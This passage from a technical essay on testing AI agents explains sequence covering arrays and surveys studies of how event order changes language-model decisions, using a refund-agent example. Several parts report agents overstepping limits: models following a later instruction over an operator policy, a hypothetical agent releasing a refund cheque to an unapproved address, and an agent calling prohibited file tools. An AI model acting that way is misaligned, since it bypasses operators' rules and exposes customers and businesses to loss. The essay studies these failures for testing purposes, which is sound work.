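The known arrays follow the same pattern. As the number of events rises from 10 to 80, the smallest array in the table grows from 9 tests to 17 at strength 3, and from 55 to 168 at strength 4. At ten events, each step up in strength multiplies the number of tests by about six. A tester designing a refund test can therefore include an extra event that might matter without adding many tests, although each run will take longer. Testers need a good reason to raise the strength, because that adds far more tests.

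For the refund's six events, the smallest known arrays are:

| Strength | Tests |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 120 |
| 6 | 720 |

Strength 4 seems worthwhile here. The better agent described earlier fails only when the identity check, the approval, the address change and the notice arrive in that order. A 24-test array of strength 4 contains that order in exactly one test, because four events have 24 possible orders and the array must cover each of them.

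Levenshtein proved that at strength *t*, *t*! tests are always enough for *t* + 1 events, and conjectured that they are never enough for more when *t* is at least 3. Mathon and Tran Van Trung found the array for six events at strength 4, which remains the only known counterexample. Gentle and colleagues proved that at strength 7, 7! tests can't cover more than nine events. Whether they can cover nine is still open.

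Greedy programs don't produce this array either. NIST's array has 38 tests, and Chee and colleagues' algorithm produces one with 32. For small numbers of events at high strength, it is worth looking for a published array before generating one.

### Seeing only some of the orders

If a full array requires too many tests, a tester could, for example, cover only some of the six possible orders of every three events. A test and its reverse cover two orders of each triple, regardless of the number of events.

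The number of tests needed to show every three events in at least three different orders grows without limit as events are added. If 17 events are numbered by their order in the first test, a theorem of Erdős and Szekeres implies that the second test contains five events whose numbers either only rise or only fall. Among those five, there are three whose numbers also only rise or only fall in the third test. These three events appear in their original order or its reverse in all three tests, so the tests cover at most two of their six possible orders. Seventeen events therefore need at least four tests. By the same reasoning, a fifth test becomes necessary by 257 events and a sixth by 65,537.

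Johnson and Wickes proved that the number of tests needed to see three orders of every triple of events, or four, grows on the order of log log *n*, which is extremely slow. For four orders and large *n*, the number of tests lies between log₂ log₂ *n* and 2 log₂ log₂ *n*.

Requiring a fifth order makes the number of tests grow like log *n* again. Each event is in the middle in two of the six orders, so if five of them appear, each event must come between the other two at least once. If we again choose a reference event and write down the 0s and 1s, any two other events have different columns, because the reference falls between them in some test. The tester therefore needs at least log₂(*n* − 1) tests to make all the columns different. With four orders, one event in each triple may never be in the middle, so this argument doesn't apply.

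Ellis, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A collection of open problems in celebration of Imre Leader's 60th birthday*, include a small example with five events and six tests:

| Test | Order |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 2 3 4 5 |
| 2 | 2 4 1 5 3 |
| 3 | 5 3 4 1 2 |
| 4 | 1 4 3 5 2 |
| 5 | 3 1 2 5 4 |
| 6 | 5 1 2 4 3 |

Each of the ten triples appears in at least four of its six possible orders, and two of them, {2, 3, 5} and {3, 4, 5}, appear in all six. The tests contain 49 of the 60 3-way orders. Seven tests in a better arrangement would be enough to contain all 60.

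I'd expect few testers to want this trade.

For ten events, seeing four of the six orders of every triple takes at least four tests, and a full array, which covers all six, takes nine. Settling for four orders therefore saves at most five tests, and the tester is no longer guaranteed to see every order. The order that makes the careless refund agent fail could easily be one of the two left out. The slow growth in the number of tests only becomes valuable with far more events than an agent test is likely to have.

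For groups of four events, which have 24 orders, there is also a growth rate in between. Ellis and colleagues' collection asked whether partial coverage always grows at one of the three rates seen for triples. Girão, Michel and Tamitegama (2024), in *Small families of partially shattering permutations*, proved that it doesn't:

| Orders that every group of four must show | Growth in the number of tests |
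|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | none |
| 3 or 4 | log log *n* |
| 5 to 8 | √(log *n*) |
| 9 to 24 | log *n* |

Girão and colleagues published the journal version in 2026. For groups of five or more events, the growth rate of the number of tests is still unknown for some numbers of orders.

A tester could also require every 3-way order to appear equally often, which is stricter than full coverage. Yuster proved in *Perfect sequence covering arrays* that the number of tests then grows at least in proportion to the number of events.

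### Covering some triples completely

The other way to use fewer tests is to cover all six orders of some triples and only some orders of the rest. Fully covering even one triple takes at least six tests. Johnson and Wickes showed that six tests can fully cover at least 17/42 of all triples, or about 40%, however many events there are. With 80 events, that is more than 33,000 of the 82,160 triples. Six random tests would fully cover about 1.5% of them.

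Results of this kind come from reusing a small array inside itself. In the simplest version, the tester divides the events into four equal groups and orders the groups according to the six-test array for four events. Each group is then divided into four smaller groups, which follow the same array, and so on. Any three events in three different groups appear in all six orders. With many events, the first division covers 37.5% of triples in this way, and later divisions bring the total to 40%. A better starting array accounts for the small remaining improvement.

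Johnson and Wickes proved that with eight or more events, six tests can fully cover at most 11/14 of the triples, or 78.6%. *Problems from BCC30* (2024), a list of open problems from a combinatorics conference, lowers this limit to 47/60, or 78.3%. The best possible share for large numbers of events is still unknown, but it lies between about 40% and 78%. For five events, the best six tests fully cover eight of the ten triples.

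The grouping method lets a tester choose which triples to cover. In the refund example, the three lookups could form one group, and the address change, the policy notice and the manager's approval could each form their own. Six tests then fully cover 10 of the 20 triples, including the one that makes the careless agent fail. Eight tests would cover all 20, so grouping saves only two tests here. It also works only if the tester has guessed correctly which events matter together.

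## Whether agents behave differently when the order changes

The first premise is that an agent's outcomes depend on the order of events. Outcomes also vary between repeated runs when nothing changes, so researchers have to compare that variation with the variation between orders.

### Separating order from repeat variation

Moafi and Vashagh compare two rates. Same-order disagreement is the probability that two runs under the same order end in different decisions, and cross-order disagreement is the probability that two runs under different orders do. If order has no effect, the rates are equal. An agent that releases the refund cheque in a random half of its runs, whatever the order, has 50% for both rates. An agent that always releases it under one order and never under another has a same-order rate of 0% and a cross-order rate of 100%.

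The gap between how often runs disagree across orders and how often they disagree within the same order can look small even when the effect matters. Suppose an agent sends money to an unapproved address in 10% of runs under one order and 30% under another. Two runs disagree 18% of the time under the first order and 42% under the second, which averages 30%. A run under the first order disagrees with a run under the second 34% of the time. The gap is only four points, although the failure is three times as common under the second order. For a yes-or-no outcome, the gap is the square of the difference between the outcome's rates under the two orders, here 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

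Mutual information measures order sensitivity in bits:

*I*(Π; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | Π)

Π is a uniform random order, *Y* is the agent's decision and *H* is Shannon entropy. *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the decision before anyone knows the order, and *H*(*Y* | Π) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For the agent that releases the cheque at random, both are 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0. If an agent releases the cheque in exactly half of the orders and always does the same thing in any given order, knowing the order removes all the uncertainty and the mutual information is 1 bit. With three options, the maximum is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

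Estimates from a few runs usually come out above zero even if order has no effect, because ten runs of each order rarely split in identical proportions. Moafi and Vashagh therefore shuffle the labels recording each run's order and recalculate. Any information that remains after shuffling is due to chance.

In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) gave 18 models the same text or images in six different orders per question, and counted a "flip" whenever the six answers weren't all the same. Every model flipped on some questions, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so 13.4% of the time. On medical questions with text passages, Gemini flipped on 20% of questions across six orders. But it also flipped on 11% across six runs of a single order, so more than half of the apparent order effect could be repeat variation. Trying more orders can raise a flip rate but never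 lower it, so two rates are comparable only if they come from the same number of runs.

Studies from 2022 to 2024 found that a language model's accuracy changes with the order of the worked examples, answer options or premises in its prompt. In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o which of two answers a person would prefer. Swapping the answers lowered its F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, from 0.53 to 0.50. These studies reordered parts of a single prompt, but an agent can also act between events.

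### Four reports in all 24 orders

Moafi and Vashagh asked models to choose one of three tree-planting programmes based on four reports. The report on equity favours one programme, the report on heat reduction favours another, and the reports on tree survival and cost favour the third. The models read one report at a time and made a provisional choice after each. The researchers instructed them not to treat the order of arrival as a sign of importance or reliability.

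Four reports have 24 possible orders. Moafi and Vashagh ran each order ten times with each of four models:

| Model | Mutual information (bits) | Same-order disagreement | Cross-order disagreement | How often it chose the programme favoured by the equity report, by order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.15 | 10% | 13% | 0–40% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.49 | 9% | 30% | 0–100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.90 | 7% | 52% | 0–100% |
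| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40 | 27% | 47% | 0–100% |

All four models were sensitive to order, to different degrees. Chance accounts for about 0.08 to 0.10 bits in each row, which is roughly half of Terra's total and a ninth of Qwen3's. Claude was the least consistent when nothing changed, so more than half of its cross-order disagreement would probably have occurred even if the order had stayed the same.

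Qwen3 never chose the equity report's programme when that report came first, as it did in the original order, but chose it in all 30 runs when the report came last. Gemini's and Claude's choices depended mostly on the positions of the heat and cost reports.

Terra chose the equity report's programme in 3% of runs under each of those orders, so a tester who had tried only these two would have concluded that order made no difference to Terra. But Terra chose the programme more often under one order in the full set of 24. In 30 fresh runs of that order, it did so 60% of the time, compared with 0% in the original order. This supports testing a varied set of orders, although it doesn't show that the set should be a sequence covering array.

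The size of the effect seems to depend more on which events move than on how many pairs change places. Moving the equity report from first to last reverses three pairs and took Qwen3 from 0% to 100%. Another order that reverses three pairs left it at 0% in 15 runs.

Moafi and Vashagh also put all four reports in a single prompt. Qwen3's choice still changed with their order, so the effect doesn't require a separate turn for each report. Rewording the prompts and reports made no difference to Qwen3, but part of Gemini's response depended on the letter attached to an option rather than the option itself. With three reports, the information beyond chance fell to almost nothing for Terra and Gemini. Removing a report also changes the decision, however, so this doesn't show that agents are less sensitive to order when there are fewer events.

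In a similar task about water supply, Terra, Gemini and Claude each made the same choice in all 60 runs, 30 under each of two orders. Qwen3 again went from 0% to 100% when the order changed. An agent can therefore be sensitive to order in one task and show no sensitivity in another, at least under the orders tested.

These experiments are better evidence about models than about deployed agents. Moafi and Vashagh replayed prepared reports instead of running live tools, which isolates the effect of order but doesn't show how often each order would arise. The tasks are synthetic and have no correct answer, so a changed choice isn't necessarily a mistake.

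The models also did little or no reasoning before they answered, and more reasoning might help. In Paruchuri and colleagues' tests, a larger reasoning budget cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's flips on hard medical questions from 41% to 28%, but made almost no difference on easier ones.

### Acting before everything has arrived

An agent can also be sensitive to order because it acts on incomplete information. In *The Scheduler Is a Hidden Retriever*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions that require facts from several documents. They gave the agent six documents and left another that it needed in a searchable collection. They delivered the six documents in eight different orders and ran each order twice.

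In one example, the agent had to compare the death dates of two film directors. In each of two runs, it could search once, after two documents had arrived. In the first run, it had already received a page naming one of the directors, K. Subash, so it searched for his biography and found the date. In the second, it used its search to find out who that director was. The agent eventually had his name in both runs, but it had the date and answered correctly only in the first.

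Ren and colleagues measured how much the retrieved documents differed. If *A* and *B* are the sets of documents that two runs retrieved, the distance *d* between the runs is the share of all those documents that only one run found:

*d*(*A*, *B*) = 1 − |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Two runs that retrieve five documents each, with three in common, have a distance of 4/7, or 57%. For orders π and σ, with runs 1 and 2 of each, the effect beyond repeat variation is:

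½[*d*(π₁, σ₂) + *d*(π₂, σ₁)] − ½[*d*(π₁, π₂) + *d*(σ₁, σ₂)]

The measure is the difference between runs under different orders minus the difference between repeated runs under the same order. When the agent could search after two arrivals, this ranged from 11.6 to 23.8 percentage points across four sets of questions and two models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna.

The researchers then separated the order in which an agent reads documents from the choice of documents it has when it searches. In one version, the agent took notes as each document arrived. In the other, it read all the documents received so far in a fixed, sorted order. The table gives the excess difference for GPT-5.6 Luna on two benchmarks, in percentage points:

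| When the agent could search | How it read the documents | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| After two arrivals | As they arrived | 12.7 | 11.7 |
| After two arrivals | Sorted | 12.5 | 11.2 |
| After all six | As they arrived | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| After all six | Sorted | 1.2 | 0.1 |

Sorting the first two documents to arrive barely reduces the effect of delivery order, because a different order can still give the agent a different pair. Waiting for all six documents removes most of the effect.

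The averages probably understate what happens when the agent starts with different documents. The eight orders were an original order, the five made by swapping two neighbouring documents in it, its reverse, and a rotation by half. Five of these begin with the same two documents, so an agent that sorts them gets identical input in 10 of the 28 comparisons between orders. On one set of questions, DeepSeek's average with sorting was 21.7 points. If the 10 identical comparisons contributed nothing, the other 18 averaged about 34 points.

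The effect lasted after the remaining documents arrived. Ren and colleagues asked each agent what it would do next but didn't carry out its proposal. The documents these proposals would have retrieved still differed by 5.5 to 14.7 points beyond the variation between repeated runs. In a separate test with GPT-5.6 Luna, agents could search a second time after everything had arrived. The full set of documents retrieved differed by 10.4 points when the agent had first searched early, compared with 2.4 points when it had waited.

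Waiting improved answers in some cases but not others. On questions comparing two films, note-taking DeepSeek agents that waited found the missing document in 79.6% of runs, compared with 13.2% for those that searched early. Waiting also raised their accuracy from 59.5% to 89.8%. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, waiting made little clear difference to the note-taking agents. DeepSeek agents that read a sorted batch scored 8.9 points lower on HotpotQA after waiting, because they rarely searched once they had all six documents.

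In the test with two searches, agents that started early were slightly more accurate (43.6% compared with 40.9%), but the documents they found depended more on the order of delivery. A tester who looked only at average accuracy would miss this dependence on order.

Checking only the final answer can also miss much of the effect. On the film comparisons, searching early changed DeepSeek's retrieved documents by 21.5 points more than repeating the same run did, but changed its answers by only 2.5 points more. On questions that require a chain of facts, the figures were 21.6 and 12.1 points.

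For the refund, this means that the tester has to control when the agent can act as well as the order of the events.

### Lists, memory and subtasks

Order can also vary within a single event. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) reversed the list of orders or reservations in the customer's account in 40 customer-service tasks and checked which record the agent opened first. In the retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna opened the record at the top of the original list first in 96.7% of runs, but never opened it first when it was at the bottom. Across three models and two kinds of task, reversing the list changed how often the agent opened that record first by 63.3 to 98.3 percentage points.

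This effect is large, but it isn't a failure, because the rules allowed either record to come first and opening one changes nothing in the database. A plan that specified which record to prioritise almost completely overrode the list order. In a separate experiment with complete customer-service tasks, switching the plan's priority changed the success rate by −7.7 to +5.1 points, and none of the differences was statistically clear.

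A sequence covering array for the refund's six events wouldn't vary the order of records inside the payment lookup. The tester should either keep that order fixed or vary it deliberately. Otherwise, two runs with the same order of events may differ because the records were in a different order, rather than because of variation between repeats.

In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) found a similarly harmless sensitivity to order in logic puzzles with several correct solutions. When they reversed the order in which a puzzle listed its possible values, all six models they tested gave one predicted solution more often, by 30 to 52 percentage points, but both the old and the new solution were correct.

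The harness can introduce order sensitivity of its own, for example by discarding old records. In *RoutePrism*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) fed the same conversation records to several memory programs in the original order and in reverse. They selected 63 questions whose correct answer should be the same either way. One program kept only the last three records to arrive, so reversing the order could change the evidence the model received even though the user's history was the same.

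With that program, answers under the two orders disagreed 49 points more often than repeated answers under the same order. Average accuracy changed by only 2.8 points, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. When reversal removed the one record that supported the correct answer, accuracy was 27%. Putting that record back raised accuracy to 92%, but adding a different one didn't help. So when an agent fails under a particular order, the model may not be the cause.

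Subtasks can also compete for a limited resource. Ren and colleagues split questions into two parts that each needed a search, but allowed only one search in total. In one version, the harness gave the search to whichever part asked first. In another, it used a fixed priority. The first version added 21.6 points to the order-dependent difference in retrieved documents, although the parts asked for nearly the same things under every order. Accuracy was almost identical in the two versions, at 74.1% and 74.5%.

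There is less evidence about the order of whole tasks. *Bayesian-Agent* (2026) tests an agent that revises its own skills as it works. Running the same 80 tasks in a different order changed its accuracy from 85.0% to 83.8%, a difference of one task. Early results can still affect later ones by changing the agent's skills, but comparing only two orders is a weak test of how often they do.

### Where order made little difference

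Several studies found almost no effect from changing the order. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) studied conversations in which users gradually disclose personal information. It rearranged the disclosures but kept their average depth, their greatest depth and the position of the deepest one. Significant differences appeared in only 5 of 416 comparisons for conversations that became more personal, and in 1 of 416 for those that became less personal.

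*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) tests models that ask questions until they have enough information to solve a problem. Reordering the rules and facts in the prompt did not change any model's results beyond run-to-run variation in either of two domains. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tests whether a requirement's position in a list predicts whether the model satisfies it. Position explained less than 0.5% of the variation, though earlier work had reported that reordering requirements could change performance by up to 25%.

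Paruchuri and colleagues also found no reliable effect from the order of tool descriptions when the request made clear which tool to use. Order may matter most when pieces of information compete, as the four tree-planting reports did, and least when the agent can use all of them or has an obvious choice. This explanation would fit many of these results, but it is tentative because the studies used different models and tasks.

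Experiments on user messages can also change other things along with the order. An earlier study split a user's request into several messages and revealed them in random order. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) instead puts the pieces in a logical order, so that a drop in performance can't come from the shuffling. A refund test should likewise compare the same messages in two different orders, because comparing them with a single long message would change both the number of messages and their order.

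### When an agent should respond to order

In exactly half of the refund's 720 orders, the approval comes before the address change and the agent should hold the cheque. If the careless agent and a careful one both behave consistently, mutual information gives opposite results depending on what the tester measures:

| Agent | Between order and decision | Between order and pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
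| Careless | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Careful | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The careless agent releases the cheque whatever the order of events, so the order affects only whether it fails, not what it does. To test the first premise, a tester needs to measure both what the agent did and whether it passed. Moafi and Vashagh's tasks had no correct answer, so agents couldn't pass or fail them.

Following the later of two instructions can be the right response, for example when a customer corrects her own address. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested 14 openly available models on pairs of instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as two different naming styles for the same field. They tested most models both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 26 combinations. When the user's instruction and a saved note shared one message, the models followed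 whichever came first 72% to 95% of the time. When the two were in separate messages, the models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time, and in 16 of the 26 combinations they followed the later one more often.

A harness can change which of two instructions an agent follows by combining their messages into one, even if the instructions stay in the same order. So when several events arrive between two model calls, the tester should record how the harness grouped them as well as their order.

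An agent shouldn't always follow the later of two conflicting instructions. For example, a customer can change her address, but she can't cancel the shop's rule about approvals. In most conflicts, every Qwen model that Laddha and colleagues tested followed the later instruction over an operator's policy placed first in the system message. The two gpt-oss models usually followed the policy when they acted. Testers can't rely on the agent to point out a conflict, because by the researchers' keyword count, at most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions mentioned a conflict or hedged.

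Agents sometimes follow an earlier instruction when a later one should override it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent whose prompt began with an instruction to read a reference file. A later line prohibited using file tools if they were unavailable, but the agent still tried to open the file in two of the four cases that had been timing out. Moving the exception to the top and stating that it took priority fixed both cases. Because the position and wording changed together, this example can't show which mattered.

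Making an agent completely insensitive to order can also make it worse. Ren and colleagues prove this for agents that have to search before all their documents have arrived. Suppose three sets of documents are each missing a different document, but all three can begin with the same two uninformative ones. An agent that must behave the same way under every order has to search the same way for all three sets, even when the first two documents it receives reveal what is missing. If one search can find only one of the missing documents, the agent fails at least two-thirds of the time on average.

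An alternative to waiting for every document is to wait only for those relevant to each part of the question, so an agent can work on one part while documents for another are still arriving. With this method and a fixed rule for deciding which part gets to search, the excess difference in retrieved documents was at most about one point. Accuracy was similar to that of agents that waited for every document.

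Agents can also respond too little to a change in order. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use the latest value after a series of updates. In one comparison, they moved an old preference, clearly labelled as history, closer to the question and kept the messages otherwise the same. Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value 36.7% of the time after the move, up from 14.8%, while GPT-4o never gave one in either version.

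Newer models handle simple updates well but can still lose track of the current state in long logs. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs of 2,048 operations and asked about the current state. Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Opus answered 18, although nine of Opus's other 22 responses reached the output limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when they received the final state directly.

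Another test more closely resembled the refund's approval problem. In 17 logs, an operation took effect only when a later line confirmed it, so the model had to apply the operation to the state at confirmation, which could have changed since the operation first appeared in the log. Opus answered 12 of the 17 questions correctly, compared with 16 when each effect appeared in the log at the point where it happened. The sample is too small for a precise estimate.

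## How many events an order-dependent failure involves

Each step up in strength takes several times as many tests, so a tester choosing a strength needs some idea of how many events a failure depends on.

NIST's reviews of failure reports are the basis for the view that a failure often depends only on whether one event came before another. For example, a system might fail when someone connects one device while another is already connected. NIST gives no counts, and Colbourn, in *Linear Extensions and Sequence Covering Arrays*, just assumes that errors come from *t* or fewer events in a certain order. The order of two events doesn't always explain a failure. When Kuhn and colleagues tested the military system with an array of strength 3, they found several errors that they couldn't attribute to the order of any two events.

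### Counts from ordinary software

In *Black-Box Testing Mobile Applications Using Sequence Covering Arrays*, Ratliff (2018) reviewed 592 reports of Android vulnerabilities and found 49 that a sequence of events could trigger. Most of the 49 needed only one event, about 90% needed at most three, and none needed more than four. Ratliff had expected most to need many events, reasoning that developers would have caught the simple ones before release.

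The one-event bugs make these figures look too favorable, because any test in an array would trigger them, whatever the order. About five of the 49 bugs needed four events. If more than half needed just one, those five are at least a fifth of the bugs that could depend on order.

Counting events also takes judgement. In one case, a guest user could change a phone's Wi-Fi settings, and the changes remained for the owner. That takes three events (switch to the guest account, change the settings, switch back), or only two if the fault is that guests can open the settings at all. Ratliff counted three, and used the higher number whenever a case was unclear. Ratliff also left out vulnerabilities that depended on particular data, which would exclude a refund agent that mishandled early approvals only for very large cheques.

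In *Learning from Mistakes* (2008), Lu, Park and colleagues examined 105 concurrency bugs from MySQL, Apache, Mozilla and OpenOffice. Concurrency bugs appear only when parts of a program that run at the same time interleave in a particular way. For each bug, the researchers looked for the smallest set of memory accesses or lock operations whose order guarantees the failure, whatever else the program does. That is almost exactly the second premise, although a memory access is much smaller than an event in an agent's run.

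Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, counted the input events behind 198 failures in systems that store or process data across many machines. One of their examples resembles the refund. A user uploads some data, and the system queues version 100 for copying. The user then adds to the data, which makes it version 101, but the queue still lists version 100. When a second machine starts up, the first machine doesn't send it a copy because the version numbers don't match. The data stays on one machine, and the user could lose it.

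The table leaves out failures that need only one event:

| | Lu and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that need more than one event | 98 of 105 | 77% of 198 |
| Of these, need only two | 26% | 65% |
| Need at most three | 80% | 87% |
| Need at most four | 92% | 94% |

Testing at strength 2 could therefore miss between a third and three-quarters of these failures, strength 3 between 13% and 20%, and strength 4 between 6% and 8%. The right-hand column includes some failures that don't depend on order. Yuan and colleagues found that order mattered in 88% of failures involving several events, but didn't break this figure down by the number of events.

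Both samples contain only failures that somebody noticed, reported and explained, and Lu and colleagues chose reports that clearly described the cause. A failure that needs seven events in one exact order occurs rarely and is hard to diagnose, so the table probably undercounts such failures. However, the systems that Yuan and colleagues studied had already been thoroughly tested, which would have removed many of the simpler failures.

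*A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that 98.5% of 200 bugs needed no more than two threads, the strands of a program that can run at the same time. Two threads can perform any number of operations, so a tester can't use this figure to choose a strength. The study also found that 27.5% of the bugs appeared only when a particular interrupt occurred, such as a signal from a hardware device. Many testing tools ignore interrupts. An array of any strength can also miss a failure if the tester leaves the crucial event off the list.

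### Bug depth

A failure can also be measured by its ordering constraints, each of which requires one particular event to come before another. In *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (2010), Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues define the depth of a bug as the smallest number of these constraints that is enough to trigger it.

If one thread uses an object before another has created it, the depth is 1. If a thread checks that an object exists and then uses it, but another thread deletes the object in between, the depth is 2, because the deletion has to come after the check and before the use.

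The depth of the refund failures depends on how careful the agent is:

| Agent | Order that makes it fail | Depth | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts any approval in its history | approval, address | 1 | 2 |
| Follows the second-approval rule once it has read the notice | approval, address, notice | 2 | 3 |
| Also ignores approvals that arrive before the identity check | identity, approval, address, notice | 3 | 4 |

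When the constraints form a chain like this, the number of events is one more than the depth. But constraints don't have to share events, so a bug of depth 2 can involve four events. For example, two threads deadlock when one has locked *a* and tries to lock *b* while the other has locked *b* and tries to lock *a*, so neither can continue. This needs two constraints, one on which thread locks *a* first and one on which thread locks *b* first, and they involve four separate lock operations.

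A tester who treats depth 2 as a reason to choose strength 3 can miss a failure that involves four events. Suppose an agent fails whenever the payment record arrives before the stock record and the notice arrives before the address change. This happens in 180 of the 720 orders, but in none of the ten tests in NIST's array. By coincidence, the first constraint holds in five of the tests and the second holds only in the other five. In an array of strength 4, at least six tests would trigger the failure, because six of the 24 orders of these four events satisfy both constraints.

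Burckhardt and colleagues also show that a check in the program can make a bug deeper. Suppose the second thread uses the object only if a flag marks it as ready, and the first thread sets the flag too early. The bug then has two ordering constraints instead of one, because it appears only if the flag is set before the check and the object is used before it exists. The refund agents follow the same pattern, since each extra precaution adds an event to the order that makes them fail. If this holds more widely, better agents will fail less often, but finding their remaining failures will require testing at higher strengths.

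### Whether language models follow the same pattern

Few events matter in an ordinary program because the program keeps only a small part of its history, such as a flag for whether a device is connected. Events that don't change the stored values can't affect what happens later. The harness around an agent is an ordinary program, so the counts above are a reasonable guide to the harness's failures. But a language model rereads its whole context before each step, and any event in that context could influence the result.

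Moafi and Vashagh's experiment, which delivered four tree-planting reports in all 24 orders, offers some evidence. In a separate set of runs, they took the first order in dictionary order for each possible number of reversed pairs and ran it 15 times. If the reports are numbered as they originally arrived, this gives the orders below. The last four columns show how often each model chose the programme that the equity report favours.

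| Pairs reversed | Order of the reports | GPT-5.6 Terra | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Qwen3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | equity, heat, survival, cost | 7% | 40% | 0% | 87% |
| 1 | equity, heat, cost, survival | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 2 | equity, survival, cost, heat | 0% | 40% | 0% | 67% |
| 3 | equity, cost, survival, heat | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | heat, cost, survival, equity | 0% | 0% | 100% | 67% |
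| 5 | survival, cost, heat, equity | 0% | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| 6 | cost, survival, heat, equity | 0% | 0% | 100% | 93% |

The rates don't rise steadily with the number of reversed pairs. Qwen3's rate jumps only once, when the equity report moves from first to last.

Claude's results show the risk of relying on strength 2. The first and last rows are an order and its reverse, so they form a strength-2 array. Claude chose the programme in 87% of runs under one and 93% under the other. A tester who tried only those two orders would see almost no effect and would miss that Claude never chose the programme under the order with three reversed pairs.

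No single pair explains Gemini's choices either. Gemini chose the programme in 40% of runs under two of the orders in the table, and in 93% of runs under another order (heat, survival, cost, equity). The only pair in the same order in all three is survival before cost. But survival also comes before cost in the order with five reversed pairs, where Gemini never chose the programme, so the position of at least one other report must also affect its choice.

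Qwen3 responds mainly to the equity report, while Gemini and Claude respond mainly to the heat and cost reports. A tester therefore can't find the important events with one model and then test another model on only those events. An array that treats all events equally avoids this problem.

Moafi and Vashagh also removed each of the four reports in turn and averaged the results. If a model's choice depends on the order of two reports, and the effect disappears when either is missing, removing one of the other two leaves the effect intact, so the average should be half the original effect. If the choice depends on three reports, only one removal leaves the effect intact, so the average should be a quarter of the original. If it depends on all four, the average should be zero.

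| Model | Information from order beyond chance, four reports (bits) | Three reports (bits) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.40 | 0.02 | 5% |
| Qwen3 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 63% |

Gemini's result suggests that all four reports matter, while Qwen3's and Claude's are closer to what two reports would give. Terra's original effect was too small to conclude much from. The calculation is rough because removing a report also changes which programme looks best, and a month passed between the two sets of runs. Despite Claude's figure, its choice can't depend only on the order of a single pair of reports, since it chose the same programme under one order and its reverse but a different one under an order in between.

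### What a re-analysis would have to show

Moafi and Vashagh have published the raw outputs for all 24 orders. Someone could treat one of the choices as the failure and use the outputs to check which strength would have been enough to detect it.

Strength 2 would be enough only if the order of two of the reports produced the choice regardless of the other two. Each 2-way order occurs in 12 of the 24 orders, so the choice would have to be common in all 12. For strength 3, the analyst would need three reports in a particular order. That order occurs in four of the 24, one for each place where the fourth report can go, so the choice would have to be common in all four.

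Qwen3 looks like the best candidate for strength 2, because about half of its 24 orders lead to the programme that the equity report favours. A rule about relative order, such as "heat before equity", would give exactly half, but so would a rule about position, such as "equity third or fourth". The two rules give different predictions for some orders. Only the first predicts the equity report's preferred programme for the order heat, equity, survival, cost, and only the second predicts it for survival, cost, equity, heat.

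A formula based only on pairs of events can fit a model's behaviour well even when a failure depends on the order of more than two events. Suppose each of the six pairs among four events makes the model slightly more inclined towards a bad choice in one order and slightly less inclined in the other, and the model makes that choice only when all six pairs are in the order that favours it. A formula that uses only the order of each pair would describe this model perfectly, but the failure would occur in only one of the 24 orders, so the tester would need strength 4.

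Having only ten runs of each order is another limit, because a model that makes a choice a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of never making it in a given set of ten. With 12 two-way and 24 three-way orders to pick from, one could also fit well by luck. An analyst should find the rule in half of the runs and check it on the other half.

A clear result for four reports wouldn't show that three events are still enough when there are ten. Researchers could test that by adding unrelated events among the reports and checking whether the same three reports still decide the outcome wherever the new events arrive.

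### When position matters

Suppose an agent fails only if the policy notice is the last thing it reads. The notice must then come after every other event, so this failure involves all *n* events and has depth *n* − 1. The results from Moafi and Vashagh suggest that such failures are possible. Most of the models changed their provisional choice about once per run, usually after the second report, so some positions in the sequence may matter more than others.

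No strength below *n* guarantees a test in which the notice comes last. A set of tests can contain every possible order except those that end with the notice and still cover every *t*-way order for any *t* below *n*. If a *t*-way order ends with the notice, at least one other event is left to put after it. If it ends with a different event, the tester can put all the remaining events before that event.

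In practice, large arrays have fewer tests than events, so some events never come first and some never come last. NIST's strength-3 array for 25 events has 24 tests, so at least one event never comes last. With 40 events and 32 tests, at least eight never do. Arrays with fewer tests leave out more events. The smallest known array for 40 events has 15 tests, so at least 25 events never come last.

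The refund has few enough events to avoid this problem. Each of its six events comes last in at least one of the ten tests, although the array still misses some of the middle positions.

The usual remedy is to add all *n* rotations of one order, as in the Latin square for four events. With NIST's arrays, this brings the total to 49 tests for 25 events and 72 tests for 40 events. Some rotations may already be in the array. For example, test 3 in the refund array is a rotation of test 1, so rotating test 1 adds only four new tests.

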